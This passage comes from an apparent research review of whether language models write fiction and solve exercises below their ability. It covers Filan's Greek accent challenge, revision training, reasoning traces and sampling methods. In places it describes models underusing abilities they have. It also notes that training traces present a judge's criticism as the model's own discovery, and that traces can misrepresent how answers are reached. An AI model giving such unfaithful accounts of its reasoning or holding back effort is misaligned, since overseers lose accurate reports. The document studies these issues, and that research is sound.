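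Gwern finally found a prompt that worked by asking for ten ways to continue the poem, a critique and star rating of each, and at least two rounds of line-by-line editing on the best. Gwern pooled the results from four models. Kimi K2 Thinking picked out the winning idea, which came from Gemini 3 Pro.

A lack of exposure to poetry is unlikely to explain the decline after 2022, since earlier models in the same family wrote more inventively. Later training might have hidden that ability or erased it, and only a hidden ability counts as underelicitation. Gwern's failed attempts to fix the problem are consistent with either possibility. The recovery is too, because it came with new models, and the successful poem also involved a long procedure, four models and a human editor.

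### The Ancient Greek challenge

An exercise with right answers provides a cleaner test of whether a model has abilities it doesn't show. *Retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* (Filan, 2026) describes Opus 4.6 giving wrong answers to a fill-in-the-blanks exercise from a beginner's Ancient Greek textbook. On 7 April 2026, Filan challenged readers who knew no Greek to get the model to answer correctly. This imitates a situation in which people want work from an AI that they can't check.

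The accents were the difficult part, because they change with the neighbouring words. The rising stroke over the last vowel of *Ἑλληνικός* ("Greek") becomes a falling one in *Ἑλληνικὸς λόγος* ("Greek word") because another word follows. *Νῆσος* ("island") gains a second accent in *νῆσός ἐστιν* ("it is an island"). Opus 4.6 made some of these changes and missed others.

Filan had good reason to think the model knew the rules. When he translated the passage into English and asked Opus 4.6 to translate it back, it got every accent right, although it made a different small error. It could also correct the exercise after several prompts, but only someone who knew Greek could tell what to ask about and when to stop.

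He received just over 20 submissions, and none that used Opus 4.6 succeeded. Most entrants told the model to check its work, or generated many answers and had it choose the best. One researcher spent about $100 on an automated system that divided the work among several copies of the model and included a review. Filan's impression is that these efforts did worse on average than the plain prompt with extended thinking. For some words, no attempt had the correct accent, so choosing among attempts could not help. Reviews also failed, because the model almost never identified accents as something to check.

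In one partial exception, an entrant who had failed and then learned the answer got Opus 4.6 to solve the exercise by stressing how much text it could use and how strict the grader would be. This suggests that more effort could sometimes be enough, but an entrant who knows the answer can recognise a success that others would miss.

Some readers thought the challenge was unfair because the natural reading of such an exercise is that the listed words go into the blanks unchanged. Filan replied that other exercises in the book require changes to the words, and that the model was already changing some accents. Even so, part of the failure may have been due to a misunderstanding of what he wanted.

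Anthropic released Opus 4.7 slightly over a week after the challenge began. Filan confirms that it solves the exercise on the first attempt, but only with adaptive thinking turned on. It failed in his first test, when he hadn't realised the setting was off. He has also seen a transcript in which GPT-5.4 Pro succeeded at once with a slightly reformatted word list.

Filan guesses that Opus 4.7 is more capable in general and that it may split Greek text into more convenient pieces. A commenter compared how the two models split some Greek words and found almost no difference, which counts against the second guess. Nobody has established the reason.

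The success of Opus 4.7 doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 could have done the exercise, because the new model may have learned something that the old one lacked. The evidence about Opus 4.6 is still the translation test, in which it produced the right accents when it wrote the Greek from scratch. Filan therefore calls the result both an alignment failure and a capabilities failure. The model had the knowledge but could not use it, or did not make the effort to, when the same sentences appeared as an exercise.

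The elicitation gap was zero for the methods the entrants tried. Filan thinks translating the completed exercise into English and back would have had a decent chance of working, which would make the gap large, but he concedes that someone who didn't know Greek would have had little reason to choose this method over others. People who can't recognise a correct answer may therefore be unable to use an ability that a model has.

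The knowledge a model must have is weaker evidence of underelicitation in fiction. Having read thousands of good stories doesn't prove that a model can write one, just as having read Greek textbooks didn't prove that Opus 4.6 could apply the accent rules. Filan could point to correct Greek that the same model had written using another method. The equivalent for fiction would be a method that gets the same model to write stories that readers prefer in a blind comparison.

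## What reasoning traces show, and what happens when revision is added

A reader can only guess from a finished story whether the model revised it. The reasoning trace is better evidence, at least when the developer lets outsiders read all of it. Researchers have used such traces to compare the steps models take before producing a piece of writing with those they take before giving a mathematical answer. One group then trained a model to revise more.

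### Thinking adds little to writing scores

*R²-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, one model writes a long reasoning trace and the other does not. The tests included WritingBench, a set of more than 1,200 writing tasks scored by a specially trained critic model, and AIME 25, a hard mathematics competition.

| Models | WritingBench | MATH-500 | AIME 25 |
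|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, without and with thinking | 78.2 → 79.1 | 88.2 → 97.5 | 24.6 → 73.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, without and with thinking | 71.2 → 71.8 | 86.8 → 96.4 | 20.9 → 67.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and DeepSeek R1-0528 | 78.8 → 79.0 | 92.2 → 98.8 | 43.9 → 87.5 |

Thinking tripled two of the AIME scores and doubled the third. It raised each WritingBench score by less than one point, or between 0.3% and 1.2% of the starting score. The gains on a second writing benchmark, HelloBench, were just as small. Only the Qwen3-8B comparison uses a single model with two different instructions. The other two compare separately trained models, so differences in training may have hidden or exaggerated the effect of thinking.

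Thinking added only 0.6 points on WritingBench, although there was room for a larger gain. Qwen3-8B scored about 14 points below GPT-5's 85.87, and Liu and colleagues later raised its score by 12 points with training. Even on MATH-500, where scores were high to begin with, thinking removed almost four fifths of the larger Qwen model's remaining errors. The true gain on WritingBench could still be larger than the measured one if the critic model is poor at detecting the kind of improvement that thinking brings.

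WritingBench also covers much more than fiction. Its six domains include technical, business and legal writing, and HelloBench includes summaries and answers to open questions. A low average gain on such a mixture doesn't show how much thinking helps with a short story.

### Plenty of planning, little revision

To find out why the gains were so small, Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 identify five kinds of step in the traces of three reasoning models: self-checking, backtracking, setting subgoals, working backwards from the desired result, and summarizing progress. Claude also judged whether each step helped produce a correct or high-scoring answer.

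On MATH-500, self-checking and backtracking often helped the models reach the right answer. On WritingBench, the models mostly set subgoals, such as deciding what each part of the text should cover, and rarely checked their work or backtracked. This fits the users' complaints about low effort.

The labels may not be fully reliable. Liu and colleagues told Claude that every trace was a response to "a math & science problem" and used a sum to illustrate self-checking. For writing tasks, they replaced the known answer with a scoring rubric but otherwise kept the same instructions. Claude may have missed steps that look nothing like checking a sum, such as a remark that an opening line is dull. Deciding whether a step contributed is also much harder when the answer is an essay.

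*COIG-Writer* (2025), a separate analysis of Chinese creative writing, supports the same conclusion. It sorted what models did into normal writing, deep reasoning, self-exploration and self-reflection. Models without special training did mostly normal writing and very little deep reasoning. Training on examples that included a writer's thought process produced a more even mix and better Chinese writing, but it made English writing worse, so the same habits of thought may not help everywhere.

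Models do check their work on language questions that have a right answer. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) compared traces for mathematics, formal logic and English adjective order. Evaluation became more common towards the end of the trace in all three, and on the adjective task it was also frequent in the middle. So the lack of checking in stories is probably more because there is no right answer than because the task involves words.

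A model may also leave out checks it can make. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave two models the same question about the values of a function. Qwen3 worked out the answer, then recalculated each value and added them up again. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b went straight to the same correct answer. Its mathematical traces were generally much shorter and lacked the self-checking loops of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. How much a model checks in writing can depend on how its developers trained it, even when checking is easy. If the same is true of stories, training might add the missing steps.

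### Training a model to revise

Liu and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. They divided faults in a text into matters of taste, which nobody can verify, and errors a judge can point out, such as repetition, wrong facts or a misread request. They assumed reflection could fix such errors, much as it fixes errors in mathematics.

They started from 20,000 creative writing prompts, which Wang and colleagues had collected, and 10,000 requests for research reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote two rubrics for each prompt. One listed what the request required, and the other described general qualities such as clarity and creativity. The researchers then selected the prompts on which a Qwen model's answer fell furthest below a reference answer, and used a loop between a writer model and a judge model to build training examples:

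1. The writer plans and produces a first draft.
2. The judge, again Claude, scores the draft against the rubrics and explains its faults.
3. The writer turns this feedback into a passage of reflection, as if it had found the faults itself. Its instructions forbid any mention of outside feedback and suggest phrases such as "Wait, I notice that". The passage has to explain each problem and supply replacement text.
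4. The writer revises the draft to match the reflection.
5. The judge scores the revised draft, and the program keeps the reflection and the revision only if the score has gone up.

The loop runs for at most three rounds and stops earlier if the draft reaches a target score. The finished example's trace contains the initial plan, the first draft and the reflections that were kept, and its answer is the last successful draft.

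Qwen3-8B first learned to imitate 3,000 of these examples, then trained with reinforcement learning on another 5,000 prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the model's answer to each prompt against a reference answer and gave an answer reward A of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

The judge also picked out every reflection in the trace and asked three things about it: whether the problem was real and worth fixing, whether the proposed change fitted the rubric, and whether the final answer included the change. A reflection earned +1 if it passed all three tests and −1 otherwise. The process reward P is the average over all K reflections in the trace:

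P = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K, where each r is +1 or −1

The total reward is:

R = 0.25 × A + 0.75 × P if A is above 0, and R = 0 if the answer loses

If the answer wins and three of its four reflections pass, P is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 and the total is 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625. An answer that only ties, but whose reflections all pass, scores 0.125 + 0.75 = 0.875, because the formula puts more weight on good reflection than on a better text. A winning answer can even score below a losing one, since it gets −0.5 if all its reflections fail. This training gives a model a strong incentive to reflect only when it can find a real fault and fix it.

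Adding this process reward to reinforcement learning shortened the traces by about 20% and raised the writing's scores, so adding revision did not simply mean making the model write more.

### Where the improvement came from

Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score rose from 71.84 to 83.80 over the whole procedure. Liu and colleagues also trained several other versions to work out which parts of the procedure mattered.

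| Training given to Qwen3-8B | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None | 71.84 |
| Final answers from the writer–judge loop, without any trace | 76.70 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 78.42 |
| Ordinary traces and answers from a larger Qwen model | 78.82 |
| Ordinary traces and answers, then reinforcement learning | 80.22 |
| Reflective traces and revised answers | 80.71 |
| Reflective traces and revised answers, then reinforcement learning | 82.22 |
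| The same, with the process reward | 83.80 |

The reflective examples beat ordinary examples from a larger model by 1.9 points (80.71 against 78.82), so copying a stronger model does not account for the whole gain. They also beat the final answers alone by four points (80.71 against 76.70), so the gain does not come entirely from having better answers to imitate. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to reflection and revision.

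Neither comparison isolates the effect of reflection. The answers in the reflective examples had been revised after criticism from Claude, while the larger Qwen model's answers had not, so better answers may explain some of the 1.9 points. The version trained only on final answers had no trace, so it also lacked the initial plan and first draft, and some of the four points may come from having a trace at all. A cleaner test would keep the revised answers and the plan and remove only the reflections. Until someone runs this test, two to four points is a rough guess at what reflection added before reinforcement learning, out of a gain of almost nine.

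Reinforcement learning alone raised the score by 6.6 points, over half the total gain, although the model had seen no examples of revision. Its responses grew longer during training. This fits what the training-credit account predicts for retraining with a useful judge and no length penalty.

The cost was small by the standards of model development. Claude's work on the rubrics and in the loop cost $133. Imitating the examples took 40 GPU-hours on A100s, and reinforcement learning took another 580. If a budget covers this work, the elicitation gap on WritingBench is at least 12 points. But some of those points could come from new knowledge, because Claude found the faults in the training drafts and the small model may have learned from Claude's judgement.

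The experiment also doesn't show whether the model makes too little effort or judges its drafts badly, because Claude's feedback and the filter on scores made up for both problems at once.

### Whether readers would see the difference

Language models did nearly all the judging, but Liu and colleagues had three human experts review the rubric scores that three LLM judges had given to 100 answers, half of them creative writing. The experts agreed with the judges about 90% of the time. They agreed most often, at 92%, with DeepSeek-V3.1, the judge used in the reinforcement learning.

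This is encouraging, but the experts saw each judge's score and reasons before they said whether they agreed, and accepting a plausible explanation is easier than arriving at the same score independently. The answers they checked came from a Qwen model before the revision training. The experts were also not asked to rank several drafts of the same piece, and training depends on such rankings. Liu and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained models' writing, and the WritingBench critic was not among the three judges the experts reviewed.

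The trained eight-billion-parameter model scored higher on WritingBench than Gemini 2.5 Pro (82.15) and Claude Sonnet 4 (81.76). A model this small may really write better than both, but it seems more likely that the training taught it to produce what rubrics reward. WritingBench scores each text against criteria written for its task, and Liu and colleagues trained the model on very similar rubrics.

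Their examples suggest what those rewards look like. In one, from WritingBench, the task is to plan a shopping centre's anniversary. The reflections identify a clash between a light show and a celebrity appearance, raise the celebrities' fees to the market rate and add targets for measuring success. These corrections are sensible, but they are very different from throwing out a stale premise.

Liu and colleagues sorted the reflections that improved WritingBench answers into three types. About 10% brought the text into line with the request, 20% corrected facts or logic, and the other 70% improved its general quality, for example by adding detail or making it clearer. Correcting plain errors, which the researchers had compared to mathematics, therefore made up less than half of the useful revision. The revisions mostly improved qualities that a rubric can list, and none of the three types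 covers originality.

### The first word of a trace

Choosing the first word of a model's trace can test whether the model can revise, and it takes much less compute than training. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* with small models trained on a mix of examples that worked straight towards the answer and examples that stopped to check and change course. All the tasks had answers that a program could verify, and none involved fiction.

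When the researchers made a trace begin with "Okay" or "Alright", the models tended to check their work and backtrack. When it began with "To", they usually worked straight through the problem. Across four mathematics benchmarks, the opening word or phrase changed accuracy by as much as 20% and response length by a factor of up to 5.8.

One question was 66 + 50 in base 7. By default, the model added the digits, mishandled the carry and answered 116. When its response began with "Okay", it converted both numbers to base 10, redid the sum directly in base 7, checked that the two results agreed and gave the correct answer, 146. Across such questions, making the models begin this way improved performance by up to 60%. The models could do the arithmetic but usually did not work through it carefully, which is a simple case of underelicitation.

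The same opening hurt performance on easy factual questions. When a model began its trace with "The", it named Athens as the capital of Greece, but when it began with "Okay", it wrote several paragraphs of doubt and chose Thessaloniki. By default, the models tended to think too little about the unusual arithmetic and too much about capitals.

Nguyen and colleagues trace this to "forks in the road," where several continuations look equally good and the training example takes one without giving a reason. The model then learns to choose based on irrelevant features. To test this, they built problems in which a small model had to choose between two chains of equations, only one of which led to the answer. Shuffling the equations could change which chain the model chose, even though their meaning stayed the same. As training continued, the model became confident in its choices whether they were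 right or wrong.

The model's accuracy on a single attempt improved, but its coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once in many attempts, rose and then fell. When the researchers added a line to each training example explaining why one chain was correct, coverage no longer fell. A model with half a billion parameters then solved all the problems within eight attempts, even after 16 passes through the data.

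Published fiction contains many unexplained choices of this kind. A finished story shows which premise the writer chose, but rarely which ones the writer rejected or why. If the theory extends to writing, a model that learns from finished stories could learn to commit to one premise without learning how to choose it. Nguyen and colleagues don't make this argument.

They do offer a partial remedy. They had small models start each attempt at a school mathematics problem with a different likely first word, which recovered much of the lost coverage. They conclude that training had suppressed the other approaches, not erased them. The abilities were still there, but the choice of first word may matter less than they suggest. At the last stage of training, making the output more random did almost as well. Over eight attempts, one model solved 73% of problems with varied first words and 72% with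 the extra randomness, and the other solved 48% and 46%.

DeepSeek-R1's training might have created a similar split between mathematics and writing. According to Marjanović and colleagues, one stage used about 600,000 examples with reasoning and 200,000 without it. If writing belonged mostly to the second group, the model could have learned to answer story requests without reasoning first. Researchers could test this by starting a story's trace with "Okay, let me consider a few different premises" and having readers compare the resulting stories with those the model writes by default. If the stories improved, the model's usual way of starting would be part of the problem.

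### Why longer is not always better

Across the four kinds of task that Marjanović and colleagues annotated, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its longest traces on mathematics and grammatically confusing sentences, and shorter ones when it answered from a supplied passage or dealt with harmful requests. The time it took to define the problem hardly varied. Most of the difference came from how often the model went back over its first answer. None of the four tasks was creative writing, but the model might also write a short trace for a story, because it would have no answer to go back over.

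Drawing pictures with keyboard characters comes closer to open-ended design. Marjanović and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 for single objects, such as a lacrosse stick, and for hybrids, such as a cross between a dog and a shark. Responses for hybrids were shorter, averaging about 7,200 characters against 9,000 for single objects, though the researchers had expected hybrids to need more thought. The reasoning for an elephant crossed with a snake contained no trial drawings.

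The traces for single objects often contained several drafts, but the model rarely improved one. It usually started again from scratch, and sometimes dropped a good drawing because it might be "too complex". Asking for more drafts would do little to fix the model's failure to build on them or choose well between them.

Even in mathematics, more thinking helps only up to a point. Marjanović and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 attempt each of 30 competition problems 50 times and grouped the attempts by length. Accuracy across the whole set rose with length and then fell. Qwen3 and gpt-oss showed the same pattern. On easier school problems, cutting DeepSeek-R1's output by nearly half reduced accuracy only slightly.

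These results don't prove that the extra thinking caused the errors, since a model that makes an early mistake may keep writing because it is stuck. But in some traces the model does reason its way out of a correct answer. One problem was to count the ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them want to sit together. The model soon found the right answer, 720, but then considered 240 and 480, and returned to the same few ideas through about twenty rounds of reconsideration. Marjanović and colleagues call such repetition "rumination".

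Newer models can also do worse with thinking on some tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual characters in a text, with one worked example in the prompt. Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without thinking and 0.819 with it. *LitVISTA* (2026) tested how well models analyse the structure of a narrative. Thinking greatly improved GPT-5.1 on some measures and made it worse on another. For DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the results with thinking were generally lower or unstable. A model that revises its own fiction has to analyse the story as well as write it, so if thinking makes its analysis worse, its revisions could suffer too.

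### How well a trace reflects the computation

All of this evidence relies on the trace as a record of how the model reached its answer, and that record is imperfect. In the drawing experiments, DeepSeek-R1's final picture often differed from the last draft in its trace, even when the model had labelled that draft as final. Its statements of confidence were also unreliable, because it would declare an answer settled and then check it again. Marjanović and colleagues say that stronger claims about how faithful the traces are would need deeper investigation.

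Trace length can also mislead. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) studied models that solve mazes and found that trace length depended on how much a maze differed from the training data, and did not reliably track the computation the maze required. A short trace for a story may therefore mean only that the request resembles the training data.

Counting steps has a similar weakness. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) prints one correct and one incorrect trace. The incorrect one contains a lot of backtracking but few checks, which suggests that the model kept changing direction without finding out what was wrong. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) likewise concludes that the position and context of a step matter more than its presence. Training a model to write "wait" more often would raise the count of reflections but might not change the stories.

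This problem is especially relevant to the revision training because, in Liu and colleagues' examples, the writer presents Claude's criticism as its own discovery. The trained model therefore learns to sound as if it has noticed something whether or not it has. Liu and colleagues require the final answer to include each proposed change, which guards against reflections that don't affect the answer. Their evidence that the reflections are useful is less direct. On prompts where the trained model reflected, its answer beat a comparison model's more than 55% of the time and lost about 10% of the time. But the two models were trained differently, so the reflections may not have caused the wins.

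Researchers learn more from changing a trace than from only reading it. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the first word, the reasoning and the answer both changed, so the written text affected the result. Researchers could run a similar test on stories by deleting a reflection from a trace, letting the model finish, and checking whether readers notice any difference.

A reasoning trace is better evidence of whether a model wrote a second draft than of whether it considered a second premise. A model might compare two premises internally and write down only the one it chose, so a trace with one premise doesn't prove that it considered no others. A model is much less likely to be able to compare two complete thousand-word drafts without writing them out, so if a trace contains no second draft, the model almost certainly didn't make one. The trace still doesn't show whether a second draft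 would have been better.

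## Prompting and sampling experiments in writing and idea generation

Researchers can test whether a second draft or a different premise would be better by having the model produce one and comparing it with the original. They can change the prompt, draw more samples or add a round of criticism. Because none of this changes the model's parameters, these experiments provide the most direct evidence of underelicitation, except where an editor or a detailed prompt supplies some of the judgement.

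The experiments measure variety, which is how much a model's answers differ from one another, and quality, which is how good each answer is. Either can improve without the other.

### How a taste for typical text narrows the output

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute mode collapse partly to the people who rate answers for preference training. Psychologists have found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. Raters may therefore favour the more conventional of two equally good answers, a tendency Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias.

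Its effect follows from the standard mathematics of preference training. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives to an answer y, and let q(y) be the answer's true quality. If raters also reward typicality, the reward is:

r(y) = q(y) + α log π₀(y)

Here α is the strength of the bias. Preference training looks for a model π that earns a high reward without moving far from the base model, and β sets the cost of moving away. The best solution is:

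π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Substituting the reward turns the typicality term into an extra power of π₀:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp(q(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Without bias, γ is 1 and training favours only better answers. With any positive bias, γ is above 1, and training also shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones that are equally good. Suppose a base model chooses among three equally good premises with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If γ is 3, the trained model chooses them 78%, 17% and 5% of the time. If γ is 10, it chooses the first one 99% of the time.

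In this account, the model can still produce rarer premises but seldom does, so a stale premise would be a case of underelicitation.

To check that the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Part of this effect may come from raters preferring clearer answers, because two correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more typical. The ratings were for helpfulness, so they don't show how strong the bias is when people judge fiction.

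### Asking for five answers with probabilities

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues prompt the model to give five responses to each request, each with a numerical probability, and to sample them at random from the full distribution. In another version, they ask only for responses with a probability below 0.10.

They reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, while a model asked for a distribution of jokes gives a typical distribution, which may resemble what the base model learned. Their proof shows that a list with probabilities can reproduce the base model's distribution, but not that any particular model's list will. In one test, they asked models to name US states. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. When asked for one state at a time, models kept naming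 the same few, such as California and Texas.

The main experiments covered poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 outputs per prompt from every method. Zhang and colleagues measured variety as the difference in meaning between outputs, using an embedding model (a program that turns text into numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers). The new prompt produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request.

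One task was to continue a story from the words "Without a goodbye". Three attempts with a direct prompt all began with a woman called Elara who has vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With the new prompt, the stories were about a friend's curt email announcing a move to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song.

People noticed the difference too. For each kind of writing, 30 raters scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

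| Task | Direct request | Plain list of several | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for several responses gave nearly all the gain for jokes but almost none for stories, where the probabilities seem to have mattered. Zhang and colleagues also report a 25.7% improvement in human evaluation scores, but the raters scored variety, not quality.

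Quality scores from Claude 3.7 Sonnet were mixed. The standard prompt lowered scores somewhat, though less in larger models. Two variants raised them in the larger models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One had the model think step by step before listing its answers, and the other asked for further batches in the same conversation. An LLM judge may share the raters' preference for typical text, so it could undervalue an unusual story.

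It is also unclear how much the probabilities contribute in general. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found the method similar to or slightly worse than a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 84.3% when it also had to state probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 88.6% and 89.8%. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) suggests that lists help for a simpler reason, that the model can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them.

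The most informative experiment used Tulu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. On the poem task, the base model's variety was 45.4%. With direct requests, variety fell to 20.8% after the model learned to imitate good answers, and to 10.8% after preference training. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked the preference-trained model for a distribution, variety was about 30%, two thirds of the base model's.

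Gwern's experience with poetry didn't show whether later training had hidden the models' inventiveness or erased it. For Tulu, a prompt brought back about two-thirds of the variety, so training had hidden that share rather than erased it. The remaining third may be gone, or a better prompt may recover it. The recovered poems were more varied, but this doesn't show that they were good.

### Connections that have to be true as well as different

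A measure of variety can reward unwanted differences, so the CREATE benchmark (Wadhwa, Singha Roy et al., 2026) counts an answer only if it is also sound. In each of its 931 questions, the model must find many chains of connections between two things, as strong and as different from one another as possible. For example, one question is about connections between the racing driver Sebastian Vettel and someone who has been a partner of Kelly Piquet. One chain is that Vettel drove for Toro Rosso, as did Max Verstappen, who is Piquet's partner.

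An LLM judge checks whether every link is true and estimates how many others could fill the same place in it. Having the same stepfather is a strong link because few people share one, while having the same nationality is usually weak. Links score from 1 to 5, and a chain scores as much as its weakest link, or nothing if any link is false. The creative utility of a whole list is:

utility = f₁ + p × f₂ × d₂ + p² × f₃ × d₃ + …

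Here f is a chain's quality and d is its distance from the most similar chain already counted, from 0 for a repeat to 1 for something quite different. The patience p, at most 1, reflects how far down the list a user will read. Suppose p is 0.9 and a model lists three chains with qualities of 4, 3 and 3. If the second has a d of 0.5 and the third repeats the first, the utility is 4 + 0.9 × 3 × 0.5 + 0 = 5.35.

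The utility score agrees only moderately with people's impressions of creativity. Two of the researchers rated the overall creativity of answers to 105 questions, and their average rating had a correlation of 0.55 with the score.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared several ways of getting more from the models:

- Adding an instruction to be creative made almost no difference. The standard prompt already asked for strong and varied connections, so the instruction may have added nothing new.
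- Asking for probabilities, as Zhang and colleagues do, produced very few valid chains. A prompt that helps with poems can therefore fail on a task with stricter requirements.
- Showing the model its earlier answers and asking for different ones (the "iterate" prompt) gave the largest gain for GPT-5-mini. It also produced the chains least like those that other models found.
- Running the original prompt several times and pooling the answers ("resampling") did best across the models they compared.

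Iterating and resampling both use far more computing power, and longer lists tend to score higher. But false or repeated chains add nothing to utility, so the extra score means the model's first list left out good connections it could find, which is underelicitation.

More reasoning within a single attempt helped less reliably. GPT-5-mini improved substantially with a larger reasoning budget, while gpt-oss-120b barely changed. Claude Opus 4.7 did poorly even on a high effort setting. Wadhwa and colleagues attribute this to its adaptive thinking, the feature that users had complained about, because the model didn't seem to reason long enough to find many chains. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last, partly because it tended not to offer connections that might be wrong, even though the prompt had asked for them.

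The traces of open-weight models suggest why longer thinking may not help. The models used sensible strategies, such as going through an actor's films and co-stars, or working backwards from the target. When gpt-oss-120b needed someone born in Newport Beach, it named one celebrity after another and rejected each because they were born elsewhere. Models also tended to revisit names they had already considered. DeepSeek-R1 similarly kept returning to the same few answers to a mathematics problem. Resampling may have worked so well partly because an independent attempt doesn't start from the previous attempt's list of names.

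### One prompt, a hundred different scores

Resampling can help only if a model's answers vary. In *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?* (2025), Haase, Hanel and Pokutta measured this variation in 14 models. They used a psychological test in which the task is to list ten words as different in meaning as possible, and ran it 100 times on each model with the same prompt. A program scores the distances between the words and compares the result with the scores of 8,907 people.

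The average result was at the 60th percentile of human scores, but individual results ranged from below the 1st to above the 99th. Only Llama 3.3 beat the average person every time. GPT-4.5 averaged the 75th percentile, with a standard deviation of 13 points, and six of its 100 attempts fell below the 50th. A tester who ran GPT-4.5 once would have had a 6% chance of judging it less creative than the average person.

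Comparing two models on one attempt each is riskier. Suppose another model's scores have the same spread as GPT-4.5's and a true average ten points higher. If the scores are roughly normal, the better model would lose a single comparison about 30% of the time. With 25 attempts per model, it would have the lower average less than 1% of the time.

The average describes what a user gets by default, while the best attempts show what the model can reach if someone can identify them. Identifying them is easy on the word test because a program computes the score. Anyone could run the test 100 times and keep the best list, but a novelist has no such program for choosing among 100 openings.

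Variation didn't help as much on a second test, which asked for unusual uses for everyday objects such as a brick. The models beat the average person, and each model's best response was about 25 percentile points above its worst. But only three of 1,061 responses, about one in 350, reached the top tenth of human performance. With that prompt, the shortage of outstanding ideas looks more like a limit of ability than a result of too few attempts.

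The prompt still affected scores. Asking for creative uses instead of practical ones raised the average from the 63rd percentile to the 71st, although the gain partly reflects the models following the instruction. On the word test, mentioning the test in the prompt raised the average from the 53rd percentile to the 60th. Claude 3.5 improved a great deal, but a small DeepSeek model got worse. Haase and colleagues ran their tests in February and March 2025, so the percentiles don't describe current models. Their warning about single samples still applies to any model whose answers vary this much.

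### Searching, correcting and revising

An older study gives reason to doubt that elaborate procedures make models more creative. In *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (2024), Lu, Wang and colleagues built the NeoCoder dataset from 199 easy programming problems on a competition site, where tests could check whether a solution worked. They made the problems progressively harder by banning techniques that GPT-4 had used. If GPT-4 used a for loop, for example, the next version of the problem might ban for loops.

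A solution received credit only if it passed the tests and used no banned techniques. Its credit was the share of its techniques that appeared in none of 30 human solutions, and the NeoGauge score is the average credit. As the number of bans rose from zero to five, the share of GPT-4's techniques that were unusual rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, but the share of its solutions that worked and avoided the banned techniques fell from 16.2% to zero.

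Lu and colleagues then tried four ways of improving weaker models. Tree search, which explores many partial programs and favours those that pass more tests, raised the share of unusual techniques by about eight to ten points at every level. The NeoGauge score rose by less than one point, because the unusual programs often failed. Self-correction and planning made more programs correct but did little for novelty. Taking the best of five samples did little for correctness or novelty. The researchers concluded that these methods do little for creativity.

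This is weak evidence about current models. Lu and colleagues tested tree search on CodeGemma-7B and the other methods on GPT-3.5, both long superseded. Even GPT-4 never scored above 1.4%, so the weaker models had very few successes to build on. The problems were also easy, and an ordinary for loop is often the right choice for easy problems, so a new technique may not be an improvement.

A more recent study, *LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), found gains from having models criticise one another's fiction. Three copies of a model, each playing a different kind of writer, wrote science fiction stories of about 300 words. The copies criticised one another's drafts, then each revised its own without seeing the others' revisions. Li and colleagues kept the revisions private because groups that read one another's work tend to converge on the same ideas.

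GPT-4o scored stories written by a three-billion-parameter Llama model on five criteria. The average score was 3.54 out of 5 for stories written in one go and 4.00 for reviewed stories. When copies of the model read and responded to one another's drafts without being assigned to review them, the average was 3.84. The stories also became less similar in wording and content to about a thousand classic science fiction novels, though Li and colleagues caution that this difference can reflect randomness.

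All the criticism came from the same small model, so the gain did not come from a stronger judge, but other features of the experiment make it harder to interpret. The reviewers looked for qualities such as better world-building, consistent speculation and deeper characters, and GPT-4o graded the stories on very similar ones. The single writer had one attempt, while the group had three writers and three rounds. Choosing the best of nine unrevised stories would have been a fairer comparison. The single writer's scores also varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 compared with 0.3 for the reviewed stories, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding very bad stories, and the best ones may be no better than before.

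Nine students rated stories on the same criteria to check GPT-4o's scores. They rated only stories from the full review procedure and no unrevised ones, so their ratings are not evidence of whether revision improved the stories.

*Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025) had models try to improve existing documents over several rounds, and people compared the originals with the revisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most correct edits, but it inserted so much text that the meaning drifted, and readers rated its revisions lower. GPT-4o made fewer correct edits but changed less, and its improvements were steadier. Across all the models, readers disliked heavy insertions even when they were correct. A prompt that demands more revision can therefore make a text worse, particularly if the model revises mainly by adding text.

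### Better sets of answers and better single answers

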